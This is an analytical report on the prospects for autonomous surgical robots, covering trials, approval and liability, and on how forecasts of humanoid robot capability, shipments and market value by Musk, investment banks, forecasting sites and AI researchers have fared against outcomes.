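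The human shape makes more sense for a surgeon's assistant than for a surgeon. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026), an operator used a seated G1 robot to hold the camera while a surgeon worked inside the sinuses of a cadaver. The picture stayed steady throughout, but the robot pressed on the tissue hard enough to endanger a live patient, and it blocked the middle of the narrow passage that the surgeon needed for his instruments. The operator couldn't feel what the robot touched, which may explain the excess pressure.

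The surgeon in that experiment was most interested in a robot that could hand over instruments or do routine camera examinations. He said that for a robot working inside a patient, "an elegant way to abort the operation is the most important aspect".

### Approval, trials and liability

A US maker can usually get a surgical robot cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues found that 44 of the 49 robots they reviewed were cleared this way, and that only 19 had published data from clinical tests. A robot that made its own medical decisions would have no equivalent on sale, so the FDA might treat it as a high-risk device, which would make the review much slower and more expensive. Some experts also argue that such a robot would be practising medicine, which in the US is regulated mostly by medical bodies rather than the FDA.

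As long as the surgeon approves every plan, the surgeon is liable. If the robot decides, an injured patient might sue the maker, the hospital or the supervising doctor, and nobody yet knows who would have to pay. Who is liable affects the price, because that party would have to set aside money for compensation. If a serious injury cost $1 million in compensation and occurred in 0.4% of operations, that would be $4,000 per operation. At a rate of 0.1%, it would be $1,000.

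A rate of around 0.4% is realistic, since surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly that share of keyhole gallbladder removals. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its robot injures fewer than 0.4% of patients. As with the factory robots, the highest plausible rate after a run without failures is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the company needs:

3 ÷ 0.004 = 750 operations without a serious injury

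The robot would have to be much safer than 0.4% to have a good chance of passing:

| True rate of serious injury | Chance of 750 operations without one |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 47% |
| 0.05% | 69% |

A single injury would raise the required number to about 1,200 operations. Even a result with no injuries would show only that the robot was about as safe as ordinary surgeons. A trial would need about 11,700 patients treated by robots, and as many treated by surgeons, to have an 80% chance of proving that a robot halves the injury rate from 0.4% to 0.2%. That trial would cover only one type of operation, and a new version of the software might require new evidence.

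Researchers could show superiority much faster on things they can measure in every operation, such as stitch spacing or the length of the procedure. Ten robots each doing three operations a day could complete 750 in 25 working days, but no responsible hospital would start that way. The first few patients would have a surgeon ready to take over, and doctors would wait weeks or months to see how they recovered before treating many more. In January 2026, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* still noted a lack of clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI.

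### What could come first, and what 2029 would require

The first jobs robots take over are likely to be those in which a mistake is easy to notice and undo. If a robot lets the camera drift, the surgeon loses a clear view for a few seconds and can stop. Mistakes are similarly easy to correct when a robot holds back tissue or keeps the thread out of the way while the surgeon sews. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) considers handling the thread a feasible target for today's learning methods. Sewing could follow, since STAR has already sewn artificial bowel more consistently than experts. Clipping and cutting will probably come later because they can't be undone, and finding the right structure in a scarred or bleeding patient later still.

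For Musk's claim to come true by January 2029, Tesla and its partners would have about two years to do all of the following:

- build a humanoid that is sterile, accurate to about a millimetre and strong enough for long operations
- have it complete whole operations on live animals, including dealing with bleeding, without a surgeon choosing the steps
- run trials on people and show better results than the best surgeons in many kinds of operation
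- win approval and settle who is liable
- make more than a million of these robots, when Tesla doesn't plan to deliver any to other companies until about the end of 2027

Learning could progress fastest. Robots went from working on organs on a bench to working on live rabbits in little more than a year, and a robot might well complete a routine operation on a live animal by itself before 2029. But the trials alone make the rest of the timetable very hard to meet, even if the software is ready tomorrow. If a robot beats the best surgeons at part of a soft-tissue operation before 2029, it will more likely be a specialised machine with a few thin arms than an Optimus.

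## How forecasts for humanoid robots have fared and how they are made

Musk's claim about surgeons is one of many forecasts about humanoid robots that set a date, and enough of those dates have passed to see how such forecasts tend to go wrong. Some predict capability, meaning what a robot will be able to do and when people can buy it. Others predict how many robots companies will make or sell, or how much the market will be worth. A forecaster can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another, since a company can sell thousands of robots that do little useful work.

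Musk gave the best-known early forecast on 30 September 2022, when Tesla showed its first prototype. He said people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years" and guessed that it would cost less than $20,000, as Krisher and O'Brien reported in *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (2022). In 2025 he was aiming for roughly 10,000 robots that year and about 50,000 in 2026, according to Barchart.

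Investment banks soon began publishing forecasts too. Electrek (2022) reported Goldman Sachs' first forecast, and Du and Isayama's *Humanoid Robot* (2024) replaced it fourteen months later. Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs* (2024) adds the bank's near-term figures. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) gives its long-range forecast, while its forecasts for China appear in Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list* and Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). Among the banks' newest forecasts, Barclays' is covered in Wright's *AI gets physical* (2026), Bank of America's in Fortune (2026), and JPMorgan's in Gunn's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says* (2026). Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026) and Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035*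 (2026) also give forecasts.

| Kind | Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Sept 2022 | Musk | People can buy an Optimus, perhaps for under $20,000 | 2025–2027 | Not on sale |
| Capability | Jan 2024 | Goldman Sachs | Humanoids become economically viable in factories | 2024–2027 | Most factory projects still experimental |
| Capability | Jan 2024 | Goldman Sachs | The same for consumers | 2028–2031 | Open |
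| Units | March 2024 | Goldman Sachs | 20,000 shipped worldwide | 2025 | 7,000 to just over 18,000, depending on the count |
| Units | 2025 | Musk | About 10,000 Optimus robots built | 2025 | Missed, with nearly 1,000 built by the summer |
| Units | 2025 | Musk | About 50,000 Optimus robots built | 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| Units | Jan 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 14,000 Chinese shipments | 2026 | Beaten by the summer |
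| Units | March 2026 | Bank of America | 90,000 shipped worldwide | 2026 | Just over 38,000 by September |
| Units | June 2026 | Morgan Stanley | 50,000 Chinese shipments | 2026 | Within reach |
| Units | Nov 2026 | JPMorgan | 300,000–400,000 built in the US per year | 2030 | Open |
| Units | Jan 2024 | Goldman Sachs | 1.4 million shipped per year | 2035 | Open |
| Units | Nov 2026 | JPMorgan | 1.5 million built in the US per year | 2035 | Open |
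| Value | Nov 2022 | Goldman Sachs | Up to $154 billion | 2035 | Open |
| Value | Jan 2024 | Goldman Sachs | $38 billion | 2035 | Open |
| Value | Early 2025 | Morgan Stanley | $1.64 billion in China | 2030 | The bank now expects $2 billion in 2026 |
| Value | Feb 2026 | Barclays | $30–200 billion | 2035 | Open |
| Value | 2026 | Roland Berger | $300–750 billion | 2035 | Open |
| Value | May 2026 | Interact Analysis | $15 billion | 2035 | Open |
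| Value | May 2025 | Morgan Stanley | $5 trillion | 2050 | Open |

### Musk's dates and targets

Musk's five years end on 30 September 2027. He will probably miss even this later date, because Tesla doesn't plan to deliver robots to other companies until about the end of that year. His price forecast has also risen. He now expects labour and materials alone to cost $20,000 to $30,000 per robot, and only once Tesla makes a million a year.

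Other companies have met a loose version of the forecast. Unitree sells a humanoid for $4,900, and the Norwegian start-up 1X rents one for household use at $499 a month, according to Fortune. But Musk had described an "extremely capable" robot, and Unitree's cheap models can carry almost nothing.

His output targets were further off than his dates. When Tesla stopped buying parts in the summer of 2025, it had built about a tenth of the 10,000 robots he wanted that year. At 400 robots a week, roughly its pace in August 2026, it would make about 21,000 in a full year, less than half his target for 2026.

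Goldman Sachs made a similar mistake about hardware, which Du and Isayama judged "mostly ready" in January 2024. They named progress in AI as the main reason for raising their forecast. Nearly three years later, Musk listed electromechanical design and durability among Tesla's unsolved problems. Roland Berger reports that advanced robot hands last less than a year in volume use, and that the industry does not expect hardware designs to settle until around 2028 or 2029.

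### Where sales beat the forecasts

In January 2026, Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids that year. It later doubled its forecast to 28,000, and in June raised it to 50,000. If makers ship as many robots in the fourth quarter as in the third, Counterpoint's worldwide total for the year will be about 54,000, nearly all of them Chinese. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks out of reach, because makers would have to ship 52,000 in the fourth quarter, over three times as many as in the third.

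Goldman Sachs's forecast of 20,000 humanoid robot shipments in 2025 was too high, but its earlier forecast was probably too low. In January 2024 the bank raised its yearly shipment forecasts by 75% to 389%. If the 20,000 figure came from that update, the earlier forecast for 2025 was roughly 4,000 to 11,000, and most counts of actual shipments are above that range.

The robots also went to different buyers than the banks expected. Du and Isayama based demand on car factories and dangerous jobs, but entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Barclays cites a Counterpoint forecast that warehousing and logistics will make up a third of humanoid uses by 2027, compared with 5% in that half-year. The strong sales are therefore good evidence that companies can build humanoids quickly, but weak evidence that the robots can do the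 work in the banks' forecasts. Morgan Stanley itself has warned of excessive competition and too much factory capacity, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

JPMorgan's forecast of 300,000 to 400,000 US-made humanoid robots in 2030 depends mostly on Tesla. Most other US makers aim for only 10,000 to 30,000 robots a year, according to TMTPost's *摩根大通：到2030年美国人形机器人产量将达30万至40万台*. Even if five of them each made 20,000, Tesla would have to supply the other 200,000 to 300,000. Its output, now about 20,000 a year, would need to roughly double every year. That is possible by the standards of past industries, but it would leave little room for another pause like the one in 2025.

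### How an adoption rate becomes a market

Forecasts of the market for humanoid robots in 2035 range from $15 billion to $750 billion, almost entirely because they assume different numbers of sales. Interact Analysis expects sales of just over 700,000 robots a year, Goldman Sachs 1.4 million, and Roland Berger 10 million in its baseline and 30 million in its optimistic case. Dividing each market value by its number of robots gives an average price of between $21,000 and $30,000.

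Du and Isayama show most clearly where such a number can come from. They picked five kinds of work and assumed that robots would replace 5%, 10% or 15% of the workers:

robots needed = number of workers × share replaced

Working backwards from their results gives the number of workers in each group:

| Work | Workers | Robots at 5% | Robots at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | 10.3 million | 514,000 | 1,543,000 |
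| Car manufacturing | 8.7 million | 434,000 | 1,301,000 |
| Hazardous chemicals | 2.0 million | 98,000 | 296,000 |
| Disaster rescue | 1.8 million | 89,000 | 269,000 |
| Nuclear reactor maintenance | 0.2 million | 11,000 | 31,000 |
| Total | 22.9 million | 1.1 million | 3.4 million |

The bank says its main forecast would cover 10 to 15% of these jobs. This can be checked. If shipments reach 1.4 million in 2035 after growing by 70% a year, and each robot lasts five years, the working fleet is:

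1.40 + 0.82 + 0.48 + 0.28 + 0.17 ≈ 3.2 million robots

That is 14% of 22.9 million workers, so the arithmetic is consistent, but replacing only 1% of them would take 229,000 robots. Du and Isayama give reasons why employers might want robots for such work, including the death rate in coal mines, but don't show that a humanoid could do 14% of it. About 2,900 humanoids went to factories of every kind in the first half of 2026. If each did a full person's work, they could replace 0.03% of the world's car workers.

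Nearly half of the demand comes from coal mining, where dust, water and uneven ground would be hard on any robot with delicate hands. The formula also assumes one robot per worker. UBTech's robots were 30 to 50% as productive as people, so an employer would need two or three to replace one person. By this method, demand would double or triple, though few employers would buy such slow robots. By contrast, Goldman's separate calculation of how soon a robot pays for itself assumes that it works twice as efficiently as a person.

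Headlines can also distort forecasts. In 2022, Goldman Sachs's main forecast was $6 billion, but Electrek reported the bank's most optimistic scenario, $154 billion. When the bank raised its main forecast to $38 billion, the predicted market value rose more than sixfold but predicted shipments rose only fourfold (Goldman Sachs, 2024). The implied price per robot therefore increased, even though the bank had found that robots were 40% cheaper to build.

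Morgan Stanley's $5 trillion forecast is based on about a billion robots being in use by 2050. *The Rise of the Humanoid Economy* (Jonas and Zhong, 2025) describes the figure as the replacement value of the robots sold into that population. If a robot lasts ten years, customers replace 100 million a year, which at $50,000 each costs $5 trillion. At $15,000, the bank's low price for poorer countries, the total would be $1.5 trillion. By May 2026 the bank valued the same billion robots at $7.5 trillion, CnTechPost reports. Jonas prefers to start from the world's wages, which he puts at $40 trillion (4 billion workers at $10,000 each), but he warns of "a lot of false precision".

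The household part of the forecast relies on guesses about who will own robots 25 years from now. Morgan Stanley assumes that 3% of American households earning $50,000 to $75,000 will own a humanoid in 2050, rising to 33% of those earning over $200,000, which gives 15 million robots. The bank's forecast for 2035 is much more modest, at 13 million humanoids in use worldwide, according to *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025).

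### What forecasting sites and AI researchers expect

On the forecasting site Metaculus, volunteers estimate probabilities and get a score once the answer is known. One question asks whether Tesla will mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027, which Metaculus defines as making at least 1,000 of an identical model. The forecast was 10% in June 2025. It was 33% in late October, after rising 15 points in a week, according to Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024). Tesla was making several hundred robots a week by August 2026, so it has very probably passed 1,000. The rules also require the robots to work autonomously, which could still delay a "yes". While Musk was far too optimistic about Tesla's ability to build robots, the volunteers were far too cautious.

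They were also more cautious than Musk about sales to the public. In October 2025, their median date for when American consumers could buy a Tesla robot was May 2029 (Metaculus, 2024). But in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, the forecast chance of a robot that learns tasks from video and costs under $20,000 rose from 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The forecasters cite better learning methods, robots that are already this cheap, and uncertainty about the question's rules, so a "yes" might require less than the question suggests.

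Some forecasting questions attract too few people for their forecasts to be useful. The 23 forecasters in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031. If annual sales grew at a constant percentage rate from 90,000 in 2026 to Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million in 2030, they would total only about 2.4 million humanoids for all purposes.

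On the play-money prediction market Manifold, *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?* stood at 74% in June 2025, and users gave 500,000 robots a 43% chance. By Counterpoint's figures, makers delivered about 54,000 from the start of 2025 to September 2026. The total should reach 100,000 during 2027, unless too many of these robots lack the two legs the market requires. Reaching 500,000 before 2028 would require more than six times the current rate of shipments.

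AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how survey questions are worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap makes the dates hard to trust. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented in such surveys.

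Researchers have done better on narrower questions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the 2016 survey's forecasts were about right overall, though robots had not yet folded laundry as the survey required. GEN-1 has since folded 86 T-shirts without help. The survey's respondents forecast robot surgeons for 2053, 24 years after Musk's date.

### Self-driving cars

In 2019 Musk promised a fleet of robotaxis by the end of 2020, but Krisher and O'Brien noted in 2022 that the robotaxis were still being tested. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, up from 50,000 in May 2024. Rides had therefore doubled about every seven months,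 after more than a decade in which sceptics had usually been right.

Driverless cars are still rare. Goldman Sachs expects about 3 million on American roads in 2035, or 1% of the country's vehicles. If humanoid robots follow the same path, people could reasonably judge them a failure shortly before they start to spread quickly.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best for robots near people, such as in homes and hospitals. An impressive demonstration there, as on the road, is little evidence about rare dangers, and regulators want evidence from millions of hours of operation. The comparison is too pessimistic for fenced-off factory work, where a dropped box does little harm and a person can pick it up. Robots can also start with AI models that didn't exist when carmakers made their early promises about self-driving.

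In other ways, self-driving is an easier problem. Barclays expects cars to lead the market for AI-controlled machines because driving data is plentiful and car factories already exist. Driving is also a single task that mostly involves avoiding contact, while a general-purpose robot has to handle thousands of objects. The early delays in self-driving are therefore a better guide to household robots than Waymo's recent growth.

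### AI software

Forecasts of AI software, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

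Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

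Even for software, forecasters underestimated AI's revenue and everyday use by much less than its abilities. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

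Todd's result may also depend on which forecasts he chose. In a survey scored by Epoch AI, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. Forecasts were also fairly close for tests of computer use and programming, but 20 percentage points too low for a hacking test.

Todd's scoring is a good guide to the learning claim for humanoids, because robots now run on models closely related to the ones he scored, and they did the Robot Olympics chores much sooner than Holson expected. It is a poor guide to supply, because a company can release a better chatbot without manufacturing gears. Someone who expected too little of AI in 2025 should probably raise their estimate of what robots will be able to do in 2028, but has much less reason to raise their estimate of how many there will be.

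Todd suggests that when an AI company's leader says something will happen in six months, it usually takes between six and 18. Applying the same ratio to Musk's three to five years gives a range from 2025 to 2037. That is too wide for planning, though it includes the Metaculus date of May 2029.

### Forecasters who sell robots or shares

Goldman Sachs says in its report that it does business with companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. It bars its analysts from owning shares in those companies, but their pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including those from investment banking. In October 2023, the bank rated 48% of the companies it covered a "buy" and 16% a "sell". It had recently done investment banking for 62% of the companies rated "buy" and 44% of those rated "sell". Roland Berger's report urges manufacturers to enter the market, and the firm earns money by advising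 them.

These interests don't explain every error. Morgan Stanley had a strong incentive to make humanoids sound exciting in January 2026, yet its forecast for that year was far too low. Interact Analysis also sells research to industry, and its forecast for 2035 is one of the lowest.

A forecast's time horizon matters more. A bank that predicts next year's shipments can ask factories about their orders, and everyone can see within months if it was wrong. Such forecasts deserve weight, even though Morgan Stanley had to double its own twice. Nobody will hold an analyst to a forecast for 2050, so such a forecast is best read as a calculation of what would follow if adoption reached the assumed level.

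A robot maker's target date is most useful as the earliest plausible date. Musk knows more about Optimus than any outsider, but he also wants it to make up most of Tesla's value, and his targets have been years too early or ten times too high. His admissions of problems and delays deserve more trust than his targets.
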